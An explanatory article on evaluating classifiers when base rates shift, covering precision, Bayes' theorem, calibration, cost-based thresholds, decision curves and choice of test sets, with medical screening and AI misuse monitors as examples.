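# Evaluating AI classifiers when base rates shift and rare errors are costly

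## Error rates, base rates and kinds of shift

A classifier is a program or procedure that sorts cases into classes. Many look for a single thing, such as cancer on a mammogram, fraud among card payments, or requests for help with a weapon among chatbot messages. Developers evaluate such a classifier by running it on a test set, a collection of cases whose true classes are already known, and counting its mistakes.

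The counts depend on which cases are in the test set. Positives, the cases that truly have the property in question, are often rare and expensive to find, and a test set with only three of them is too small to show much about how the classifier handles them. So developers deliberately gather positives. For *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues assembled 30 public medical imaging tasks, and in each one the largest class was at most about 11 times the size of the smallest. In a screening clinic the ratio can be several hundred to 1. The share of positives among all cases is called the base rate, or prevalence in medicine. If a classifier looks excellent at a base rate of 50%, most of the cases it flags can still be false alarms at 0.5%, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

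Doctors and medical statisticians have argued over this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary and the best evidence comes from them. AI developers now face it too, because they build monitors, which are classifiers that check the inputs, outputs or actions of a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) for misuse or misbehaviour.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, often a number between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the case looks more like a positive. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives, the cases that lack the property. Any reported error rate therefore depends on a threshold, even if the publication doesn't state it.

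Once the threshold stands, each case ends in one of four ways.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | True flag (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| **Negative** | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

Three ratios from this table carry most of the argument:

- Sensitivity is the share of positives that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN). Machine-learning researchers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
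- Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves alone, TN / (TN + FP). One minus specificity is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, TP / (TP + FP). Medicine calls it positive predictive value.

Sensitivity and specificity each use only one row of the table, so doubling the number of negatives in the test set changes neither, apart from chance variation. Precision uses a column, which includes counts from both rows. Doubling the negatives roughly doubles the false alarms but leaves the number of true flags unchanged, so precision falls.

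Names for error rates vary between fields, and "false alarm rate" can be confusing. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as monitors, scores each monitor on its miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and its false alarm rate, the probability that the monitor flags benign behaviour. A reader could easily take "a false alarm rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of the alarms are false, but the share of alarms that are false can be very different.

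### From error rates to precision

A hypothetical classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its developers tested it on a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, but its users will run it in settings where the base rate is 0.5% or 0.05%. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same across all three base rates, the results for 100,000 cases at each are as follows.

| Base rate | Positives | True flags | Misses | Negatives | False alarms | Precision |
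|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (test set) | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 99,500 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 99,950 | about 4,998 | 0.9% |

On the test set, about 19 flags in 20 are correct. When 0.5% of cases are positive, about one in 12 is correct, and at 0.05%, about one in 112. The number of false alarms barely changes between the last two rows, because nearly every case is negative in both. The share of correct flags falls because there are only a tenth as many positives to find.

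Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the same result in general form. The aim is P(positive | flag), the probability that a case is positive given that the classifier flagged it. The theorem sets this equal to P(flag | positive) × P(positive) / P(flag). Write π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A flag can arise in two ways: the case is positive and the classifier catches it, with probability πSe, or the case is negative and the classifier errs, with probability (1 − π)(1 − Sp). Hence

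precision = πSe / (πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)).

At a base rate of 0.5% this is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975), or 8.3%.

The formula is easier to reason with in odds. The odds that a flagged case is positive equal the odds before the flag, π / (1 − π), times Se / (1 − Sp), known in medicine as the positive likelihood ratio. For the invented classifier this ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18 at any base rate. On the balanced set the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 18 to 1. At a base rate of 0.5% they start at 1 to 199 and end at 18 to 199, so most flags are still wrong. For this classifier, a flag is more likely right than wrong only where the base rate exceeds 1 in 19, about 5.3%.

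When positives are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. At a base rate of 0.5%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of 8.3%. Raising sensitivity to 100% increases precision to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5%, with sensitivity still at 90%, increases it to 47%.

A classifier with 8% precision can still be useful. Someone who reviews the 5,425 flagged cases reads about a twentieth of the stream and finds 450 of the 500 positives. Only about one in 1,900 of the unflagged cases is positive. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much effort each case takes and how much harm a missed positive does.

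Some recent work on monitors uses the formula in scoring. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of predictive monitoring in language models, names the base-rate problem and reports each monitor's miss rate together with its precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. That figure is a rate of malicious user queries, used as the closest proxy for how often models behave badly. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of positives and has a precision of at least 70%. It describes these thresholds as lenient, but none of the monitors it evaluated met both. The invented classifier would also fail, because although it misses only 10% of positives, its precision at a base rate of 8% is 61%. At a base rate of 0.5%, a monitor would need far better specificity to reach 70% precision.

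### Base-rate neglect

People who see a sensitivity of 90% tend to conclude that a flagged case is 90% likely to be positive. This mistake, which psychologists call base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy, confuses P(flag | positive) with P(positive | flag).

The classic demonstration is Eddy's study of how physicians interpret mammograms, *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (1982). According to Galloway's *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* (2011), Eddy asked about 100 physicians to estimate the probability that a woman had breast cancer, given a malignant mammogram result. Eddy told them to assume that her probability before the test was 1%, and that mammography detects 79.2% of cancers and clears 90.4% of women without cancer. The correct answer is 7.7%, but about 95 of the physicians answered about 75%, which is close to the test's sensitivity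 and nearly ten times the correct figure.

Eddy described the sample as informal, which makes the finding weak on its own, but a randomized trial with 1,361 physicians supports it. In *Does prevalence matter to physicians in estimating post-test probability of disease?*, Agoritsas, Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) described a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity to every physician. They randomly assigned each one a prevalence of 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% or 95%, or gave no figure. In every group, between 67% and 82% of respondents chose a probability of 95–99.9%. That answer was right only at a prevalence of 25%; at 1%, the correct probability is 50%. Most physicians who were given no prevalence also chose that answer, although they did not have enough information to work out the probability. The researchers estimated that 9% of respondents knew how to do the calculation.

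People make this error even when the question does not mention sensitivity. Harvard researchers repeated a question from a 1978 study about how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease, if it affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that only 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and students gave the correct answer of 2%. The most common answer was 95%, which is the test's specificity, so people seem to answer with whichever accuracy figure is available.

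Someone who applies Bayes' theorem correctly can still get a badly wrong answer if they start from a badly wrong base rate. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 primary-care practitioners in the United States to estimate the probability of disease before and after a test. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, the median estimate of the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram was 5%, compared with 0.2–0.3% in the published evidence. After a positive mammogram, the median estimate was 50%, compared with 3–9%. Across their scenarios, Morgan and colleagues attributed most of the overestimation to the practitioners' estimates of the probability before testing.

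How far these findings apply in practice is disputed. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* objects that the famous results rest on word problems, which do not resemble a doctor's ordinary reasoning from their own beliefs. In that study, trainee doctors who believed a disease to be more common tended to judge it more likely, and their estimates of how common 24 diseases are correlated at about 0.6 with the real figures (on a logarithmic scale). Galloway's own survey is mixed too. The median answer among pathologists was 10%, fairly close to the correct 7.5%, but individual consultants' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The objection applies well to experienced clinicians and familiar diseases, but less to someone deploying a new classifier on a new stream of cases. That person has only a published sensitivity and specificity and no feel for the base rate, which is much closer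 to the situation in the word problem.

*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies. In the 13 that reported it, the proportion of participants who got the probability right ranged from 0% to 61%. Five studies found that people did better with natural frequencies, which are counts such as "8 of the 10 women with cancer and 99 of the 990 without it test positive". The counts per 100,000 cases in the table above serve the same purpose.

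### Base-rate shift, appearance shift and changed labels

The running example assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same between testing and use. When is that reasonable? Let x stand for what the classifier sees, such as an image or a transcript, and y for the true class. Any population of cases can be described by P(y), how common each class is, and P(x | y), what the cases within each class look like.

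Base-rate shift, also called label shift or prevalence shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates it with a model trained on chest X-rays in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. By January the model is finding pneumonia in 5% of patients. More people are ill, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August. The paper proves that error rates within each class do not change under this kind of shift. The classifier's output depends on the true class only through x, so if positives look as they did before, the classifier flags the same share of them, and likewise for negatives. Sensitivity and specificity from a balanced test set can therefore be used in the precision formula with a different π.

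Appearance shift is a change in P(x | y). Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a model developed on brain images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The images differ, even though tumours may be as common as before. They call this acquisition shift and distinguish it from manifestation shift, in which the disease itself shows differently in the body. For a chatbot monitor, appearance shift might mean that security professionals start asking legitimate questions that read like attacks. The theorem no longer applies under appearance shift, because sensitivity and specificity can both change by amounts that can't be calculated from the old test results.

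The meaning of a label can also change. Two hospitals may use different grading scales, or one may have senior radiologists label its scans while the other uses trainees. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, where the same image would receive a different label in the two places. It can lower a classifier's measured sensitivity even though neither the patients nor the scans have changed. Correcting for it may require relabelling part of the data.

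Annotation shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of the class given the case. Base-rate shift also changes P(y | x), since a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than outside one. To distinguish the two, an evaluator can take a particular case and ask whether its correct label would be different in the new setting, as it would be under annotation shift. An epidemic changes the odds of pneumonia among similar patients, but not the correct label for a particular patient.

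Base-rate shift is most plausible in two situations. In the first, the class produces the appearance, as a disease produces its symptoms, so a rise in cases need not change what each case looks like. In the second, the developers create the shift themselves by sampling at random within each class from the stream the classifier will later run on, but taking a larger share of the positives than of the negatives. P(x | y) is then the same by construction. Castro and colleagues point out that balancing the classes in a dataset is a prevalence shift of this kind.

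Test sets often aren't built that way, and then a difference in base rate comes with a difference in what the cases look like. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In one study of the test, which compares 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from the orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. At the 10% prevalence of a family doctor's practice, the formula then gives a precision of 78%. In another study, of a general population where 10% are infected, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%, which gives a precision of 50%. The hospital study used severe infections and orthopaedic patients, and left out the doubtful cases in between, where tests make most of their mistakes.

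Sources disagree about how much this matters. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as effectively stable, and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts. Usher-Smith and colleagues think the conditions for stability are rarely met, and cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. The textbook advice is sound when the test set is sampled by class from the cases the classifier handles in use. When the test set is assembled from different sources, the recalculated precision is better treated as a first estimate, and probably an optimistic one if those sources supplied only clear-cut cases.

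### Calibration

Some users want a probability from a classifier as well as a flag. A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases to which it gives 20% are positive. Calibration is separate from ranking cases well, since halving every predicted probability would keep the order but ruin the calibration. It also depends on the base rate. Suppose the invented classifier reports only two probabilities, one for flagged cases and one for the rest. To be calibrated on the balanced test set, it must report 94.7% and 9.5%. In use at a base rate of 0.5%, the true frequencies are 8.3% and 0.05%, so both probabilities are badly wrong even though the classifier sorts cases as well as before. Godau and colleagues measured this effect by testing neural networks on each of their 30 medical tasks with deployment sets of increasing imbalance,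 up to 10 to 1. Calibration error generally grew as the class frequencies moved away from those of the balanced development test set. They add that deep networks tend to be poorly calibrated straight after training, before any shift. Recalibration, a correction of the predicted probabilities, can remove much of the error if a good estimate of the new base rate is available.

### Rare errors inside an average

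Suppose the invented classifier deteriorates and its detection rate falls from 90% of positives to 45%. At a base rate of 0.5%, it now misses 275 positives per 100,000 cases instead of 50. Its accuracy over all cases falls from 94.98% to 94.75%. An increase in specificity from 95% to 95.23% would hide the loss completely, and a classifier that never flagged anything would be more accurate than either version, at 99.5%. Accuracy weights each kind of error by how often it can occur, regardless of how much harm it does.

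Sensitivity avoids this dilution because it is calculated from positives alone, but it is still an average. If 2% of positives are of an especially dangerous kind, a classifier that catches 92% of the ordinary positives and none of the dangerous ones still has a sensitivity of 90%. A test set of 500 positives would contain about ten dangerous ones, and unless they were labelled separately, evaluators could not distinguish those ten misses from the roughly 40 misses among ordinary positives.

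A failure that happens once in a million cases has about a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000, but it will happen around a thousand times in a billion cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about language models, which may give only safe responses in a small trial but reveal dangerous information when they handle billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. This let them predict failures at up to a thousand times the volume they had tested.

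## Stating the decision, the costs and the threshold

Whether finding 450 positives justifies 4,975 false alarms depends on what happens after each flag. A false alarm might take two minutes of a reviewer's time, or it might lead to an innocent customer losing an account. Evaluators should decide how to weigh false alarms against missed positives before testing, because anyone who has already seen the results can choose weights that make them look better.

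### What to write down before testing

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, advises researchers to write a "problem fingerprint" before choosing any metric. This is a structured description of the task, including what its users care about and how common each class is. If the invented classifier screened conversations with a chatbot, a minimal version could look like this.

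| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | All conversations on one service |
| Unit | One whole conversation |
| What a flag triggers | A reviewer reads the conversation the same day |
| Assumed base rate | 0.5%, possibly as low as 0.05% |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 unit (one wasted review) |
| Cost of a miss | 100 units |

The choice of unit changes the base rate. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, discuss software that predicts wheel failures on trains. Failing wheels are very rare, but a train has hundreds of wheels, so trains with a failing wheel are less rare. They suggest that predicting failure for the axle, car or whole train often keeps most of the benefit. The error rates change with the unit too. Suppose the invented classifier ran on single messages, and the service flagged a ten-message conversation whenever any message scored above the threshold. If false alarms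 on different messages were independent, the service would flag 40% of harmless conversations instead of 5%. Evaluators therefore need to measure sensitivity and specificity on the unit that people will act on.

The possible actions don't have to match the classes. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, gives the example of a brain scan, where the patient either has a tumour or doesn't, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. A false alarm does far less harm if it leads to another test than if it leads to surgery.

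The cost of a miss is the harm that acting would have prevented, which can be much less than the total harm from the missed event. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks but gives 1% of patients an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth giving only to patients whose risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the minimum risk would fall to 5%, even though a heart attack would be just as harmful.

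### Expected cost

Expected cost is the average cost per case. Write C_miss for the cost of a miss and C_FA for the cost of a false alarm, and count correct decisions as free. With π for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity,

expected cost = π(1 − Se)C_miss + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)C_FA.

The first term is the share of all cases that are misses, multiplied by the cost of a miss, and the second is the equivalent for false alarms. Ferrer points out that π can be the base rate expected in use, even if the error rates were measured on a test set with a different base rate. Godau and colleagues applied this to their 30 imaging tasks. The costs can be in any unit, including time or the severity of an illness, and multiplying both by the same number doesn't change any decision.

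Correct decisions usually have a cost too, since a reviewer also spends time on true flags. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, account for this as follows. If acting on a case costs C and failing to act on a positive loses L, then a false alarm costs C and a miss costs L − C, because a miss avoids the cost of acting.

Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that this style of accounting can go wrong. A dataset of German loan applicants comes with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer (the lost profit), 5 for lending to a bad one (the lost loan), and 0 for correct decisions. Suppose a bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each. It gains 1 and loses 5, so its assets fall by 4. If it lends to four good customers instead, its assets rise by 4. The two outcomes differ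 by 8, but their listed costs are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

Elkan calls such costs contradictory, but they still lead to the right decision on each applicant, because the amount they leave out depends only on whether the applicant is good or bad, which the bank can't change. Comparing total costs is a mistake when the groups have different mixes of good and bad applicants, as they do when their base rates differ. A classifier's cost at a 0.5% base rate should therefore be compared with the cost of other policies at 0.5%, not with its own cost at 50%.

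### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Flagging it costs C_FA if it turns out to be negative, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)C_FA. Leaving it alone costs C_miss if it is positive, so the expected cost of that is pC_miss. Flagging is cheaper when pC_miss > (1 − p)C_FA, which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

The threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad.

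The 50% threshold is common because software supplies it. The default in scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, is 0.5, and its tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this is most likely not optimal for the task. Godau and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of 53 publications using their imaging datasets reported no rule for turning scores into decisions. They assume that most of these picked the class with the highest score, which with two classes means a threshold of 50%. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, a case with a 40% chance of being positive should be flagged, but it falls below this threshold. Counting a false alarm as one unit of loss, the expected loss is 40 units if the case is not flagged and 0.6 if it is.

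The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated to the base rate where the classifier is used. If the invented classifier were calibrated on the balanced test set instead, even its unflagged cases would get a probability of 9.5%, so a 1% threshold would flag every case.

Costs can also vary from case to case, which changes the threshold. In Elkan's card payment example, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses its full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

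### When a classifier is worse than none

The two trivial alternatives to a classifier are flagging nothing and flagging everything. If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the total costs per 100,000 cases are as follows.

| Base rate | Use the classifier | Never flag | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (test set) | 502,500 | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.5% | 9,975 | 50,000 | 99,500 |
| 0.05% | about 5,498 | 5,000 | 99,950 |

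At a base rate of 0.5%, the classifier misses 50 positives, which cost 5,000 units, and raises 4,975 false alarms. Never flagging would miss all 500 positives and cost five times as much as the classifier's misses and false alarms combined. At 0.05%, the classifier's five misses cost only 500 units, but it still raises about 4,998 false alarms. Never flagging would miss 50 positives and cost 5,000 units, so using the classifier is now worse than using none. The classifier is also a poor choice at the base rate of its own test set, because flagging everything there costs a tenth as much.

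The break-even base rate follows from setting two costs equal. Per case, never flagging costs 100π. The classifier costs 10π for its misses and 0.05(1 − π) for its false alarms. These are equal when 90π = 0.05(1 − π), or when the odds of a positive are 1 to 1,800, which is a base rate of about 0.056%. In general, a classifier beats never flagging only if

π / (1 − π) > (1 − Sp)C_FA / (Se × C_miss).

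At this base rate, one in 101 flagged cases is positive, so precision equals the cost-based threshold. At lower base rates, a flagged case is too unlikely to be positive to justify acting on it.

Comparing the classifier with flagging everything in the same way gives an upper limit of about 8.7%. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) call the conditions between two such limits the classifier's operating range. Their graphs show this range by plotting expected cost against base rate and error costs. Ferrer reduces the comparison to one number by dividing a classifier's expected cost by that of whichever trivial policy has the lower expected cost. A score above 1 means that ignoring the classifier would have a lower expected cost than using it. The invented classifier scores 0.20 at a base rate of 0.5% and 1.10 at 0.05%.

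A score above 1 may result from the threshold alone. If the classifier rates each case on a continuous scale, its users can raise the threshold until it costs no more than never flagging, and they may find a setting that does better. Drummond and Holte simulated an ideal classifier with normally distributed scores and the best possible threshold at each level of imbalance. When classes and costs were balanced, it was wrong on 10% of cases and cost 80% less than the better trivial policy. The saving fell to about 50% at an imbalance of 10 to 1 and about 25% at 50 to 1.

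Imbalance here accounts for both the number of cases in each class and the cost of misclassifying one, so costly misses can offset the rarity of positives. At a base rate of 0.5%, negatives outnumber positives by 199 to 1, but if a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, the combined imbalance is only about 2 to 1. At a base rate of 0.05% and the same costs, it is about 20 to 1. The simulated savings also depend on the shape of the score distributions. They shrink faster if each class has more extreme scores than a normal distribution, and more slowly if it has fewer.

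### Net benefit and decision curves

All these results assume a cost ratio of 100. Vickers and Elkin, who introduced *Decision curve analysis* (2006) for medical prediction models, wanted a method that didn't depend on a single ratio. They ran the threshold rule backwards. A doctor who will act at a probability of p_t, but no lower, is treating a miss as (1 − p_t) / p_t times as bad as a false alarm. Net benefit counts the true flags and subtracts the false alarms at that rate of exchange:

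net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t / (1 − p_t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true flags and false alarms among N cases.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give an example of 100 men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. Doctors can biopsy all 100 or only the 72 who test positive for a new marker. Using the marker would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but miss three cancers. A urologist who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so the exchange rate is 1/9 of a cancer found per unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit per 100 men is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for using the marker, so this urologist does slightly better without it. For a urologist who wants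 a 20% risk of aggressive cancer before doing a biopsy, the exchange rate is 1/4, and using the marker has the higher net benefit, at 9.5 compared with 6.25.

A decision curve plots net benefit against p_t for each strategy, including acting on everyone and acting on no one. A classifier is worth using if its curve is highest across the whole range of thresholds that a sensible person might hold. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold where the curve looks best. The threshold has to come from the harms, and the curve then shows whether the classifier helps there.

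For the invented classifier with an exchange rate of 1/100, net benefit at a base rate of 0.5% is 450 − 49.75, or about 400 per 100,000 cases, which is equivalent to finding 400 positives with no false alarms. At 0.05% it is about −5, which is worse than the 0 from never flagging. Expected cost leads to the same conclusion. Ferrer prefers the normalised cost because a value of 1 always means that a classifier is no better than the best trivial policy, whereas net benefit has no such fixed reference value.

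Net benefit can also include the burden of running the classifier. Investigators ask how many cases they would be willing to test to find one positive if the classifier were perfect, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. The invented classifier's net benefit at 0.5% is 0.004 per case before this subtraction, so it isn't worth running for anyone whose answer is below 250.

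The method assumes that people act on the flags as planned, but an anxious doctor may not. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, adds that a curve drawn from past cases can't show that patients fare better when doctors follow the model, so a prospective study is needed to test that.

### When the costs are unknown or disputed

Many people object that nobody knows these costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, states that the profit from a true positive and the loss from a false positive are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a prediction without some threshold. A doctor who can't tell whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low can't use it to decide on a biopsy, so there is nothing to evaluate. They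 are right that every threshold implies a cost ratio, even a default that no one chose, but this doesn't establish which ratio is correct or lead people to agree on one.

People often don't need to agree on the cost ratio. At a base rate of 0.5%, the invented classifier does better than flagging everything or flagging nothing for any cost ratio between about 11 and 1,890. Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad should both use it. At 0.05%, the range is about 111 to 19,000, so only the second person should use it. To resolve their disagreement, they only have to settle whether a miss is worse than about 111 false alarms, which is easier than agreeing on an exact ratio.

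Reasonable limits for the threshold can come from current practice. A urologist quoted by Vickers and colleagues would set the threshold for biopsy at about 10%, but can imagine colleagues using 6% or 7%. The urologist rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5% to 20% for a complication that affects 0.8–3.5% of patients. The lower limit had to exceed the usual bleeding rate, which makes sense if doctors are right not to take extra precautions with everyone. Current practice is weak evidence about the costs when that practice is in question.

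Which model is best can depend on the range of thresholds considered. Flores and colleagues compared breast cancer prediction models for deciding who should take a preventive drug. Published recommendations set the treatment threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, tuned to a 2% threshold, had the worst average score over all thresholds but the best over the range from 1.66% to 3%. It remained the best when the limits of that range changed slightly. The researchers averaged cost over the range instead of net benefit, because net benefit gives a true positive the same value for every patient, even though some patients mind the side effects of treatment far more than others.

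A single figure for the cost of a miss is misleading if some misses are much worse than others. Suppose that missing an especially dangerous positive costs 10,000 units instead of 100, and that these are again 2% of all positives. At a base rate of 0.5%, a classifier that misses 10% of both kinds misses one dangerous case and 49 ordinary ones per 100,000 cases, at a cost of 14,900 units. A classifier with the same sensitivity that misses all ten dangerous cases and 40 ordinary ones has a cost of 104,000.

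The method is even harder to apply when losses are catastrophic. If a miss is as bad as a million false alarms, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can check calibration at that level without an enormous number of cases. Flagging everything then has a lower expected cost than using the invented classifier at either base rate. The practical options are a precaution that covers every case, such as removing a dangerous capability from a chatbot, or a much more sensitive classifier. Expected cost also treats one loss of a million units as equal to a million losses of one unit, which many people reject when the large loss is irreversible. An organisation that agrees with them can set a maximum miss rate first, then minimise false alarms within that limit. With enough cases, statistical methods can provide a guarantee for the limit.

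Disagreement is hardest to resolve when the two errors harm different people. A man deciding about a biopsy faces the risks of both the procedure and a missed cancer, so he can set the threshold by his own preference. If a company screens chatbot users for planned crimes, a false alarm harms an innocent user and a miss harms a possible victim. In Flores and colleagues' example of criminal sentencing, evaluating a classifier by its accuracy amounts to treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. Measurement can't determine how to weigh one person's harm against another's. Evaluators can report how many errors of each kind fall on each group, so that whoever sets the threshold has to take responsibility for that choice.

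### Thresholds set by review capacity

Some organisations never choose a cost ratio, because the number of reviewers or intensive-care beds limits how many cases they can act on. They rank the cases by score and flag the top K. Flores and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of decision, since whether one case makes the top K depends on the scores of all the others.

At a base rate of 0.5%, the invented classifier flags 5,425 of every 100,000 cases. If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of these and pick them at random, they will find about 83 positives. They will usually find more by raising the threshold until only 1,000 cases are flagged, because the highest-scoring cases are the most likely to be positive.

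A limit on capacity still implies a cost ratio. Suppose reviewers have time for the 1,000 highest-ranked cases. If the 1,000th has a 4% chance of being positive, stopping there implies that a miss is 24 times as bad as a false alarm. An organisation that has set the ratio at 100 should want to review every case above about 1%, so it has a reason to hire more reviewers. If the 1,000th case has only a 0.3% chance, its reviewers should stop sooner, even if they have time left. The cost-based threshold determines which cases are worth reviewing, and capacity limits how many of those the reviewers can reach.

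When K is fixed, sensitivity also depends on the base rate. If reviewers can read 100 of every 100,000 cases and the ranking is perfect, they find all 50 positives at a base rate of 0.05%. At 0.5% there are 500 positives and they find only 100, so sensitivity falls from 100% to 20%.

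## Choosing the test cases

Expected cost and net benefit are only as reliable as the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate them. Evaluators estimate these two rates from a sample of cases, and how they choose the sample determines which results will hold in use. The table lists the six usual kinds of test set. Many real test sets combine more than one kind, such as an enriched set from an outside hospital.

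| Test set | What evaluators can estimate | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split: a random part of the developers' own collection | Error rates on new cases from the same collection | Error rates where cases differ from that collection |
| Split by time: the latest part of the collection | Whether performance lasts at the same source | Performance at other sources |
| External set: cases from a source that contributed nothing to training | Performance at one new place | Performance at every other place |
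| Consecutive cases: everything that arrives in real use over some period | Base rate, precision, sensitivity and specificity at that place | Error rates on rare kinds of positive |
| Enriched set: positives or difficult cases gathered on purpose | Sensitivity and specificity, if the sampling within each class was random | Precision, without a separate figure for the base rate |
| Hard or critical set: cases that are easy to get wrong, or costly to get wrong | Error rates on those kinds of case | Average error rates in use |

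Most machine-learning developers use a random held-out split. They shuffle the cases they have collected, train on most and keep the rest, often a fifth, for testing. Testing on the held-out cases shows whether the classifier has just memorised its training cases, but it can't reveal a peculiarity of the whole collection, because both parts share it. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, argue that test data should match the population that the classifier will serve, and that a random part of the training pool usually doesn't.

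A split by time is a slightly harder test. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence for the UK's screening authorities and excluded studies that relied on either kind of split. Women come back for repeat screening, often to the same staff and machines, so a clinic's later mammograms are less independent of its earlier ones than they look. Time splits are more informative when the cases themselves change quickly, as when people who misuse a chatbot keep finding new phrasings.

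An external test set avoids this overlap, and classifiers often do worse on one. But a single outside hospital's patients, equipment and base rate will differ from those of the next hospital. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend that competitions hold out several whole datasets.

Testing a classifier on consecutive cases, or a random sample of cases, from the place where it is used shows most directly how well it works there. In *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023) tested an AI program on mammograms from an Australian screening service. They counted the cancers that doctors found at the time, those that appeared between screenings, and those found at the next round two years later. For software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, the World Health Organization advises each programme to run a short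 study on its own routine screening population, according to Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. The study should check that the chosen threshold reaches the target sensitivity and count how many people would be sent for further tests.

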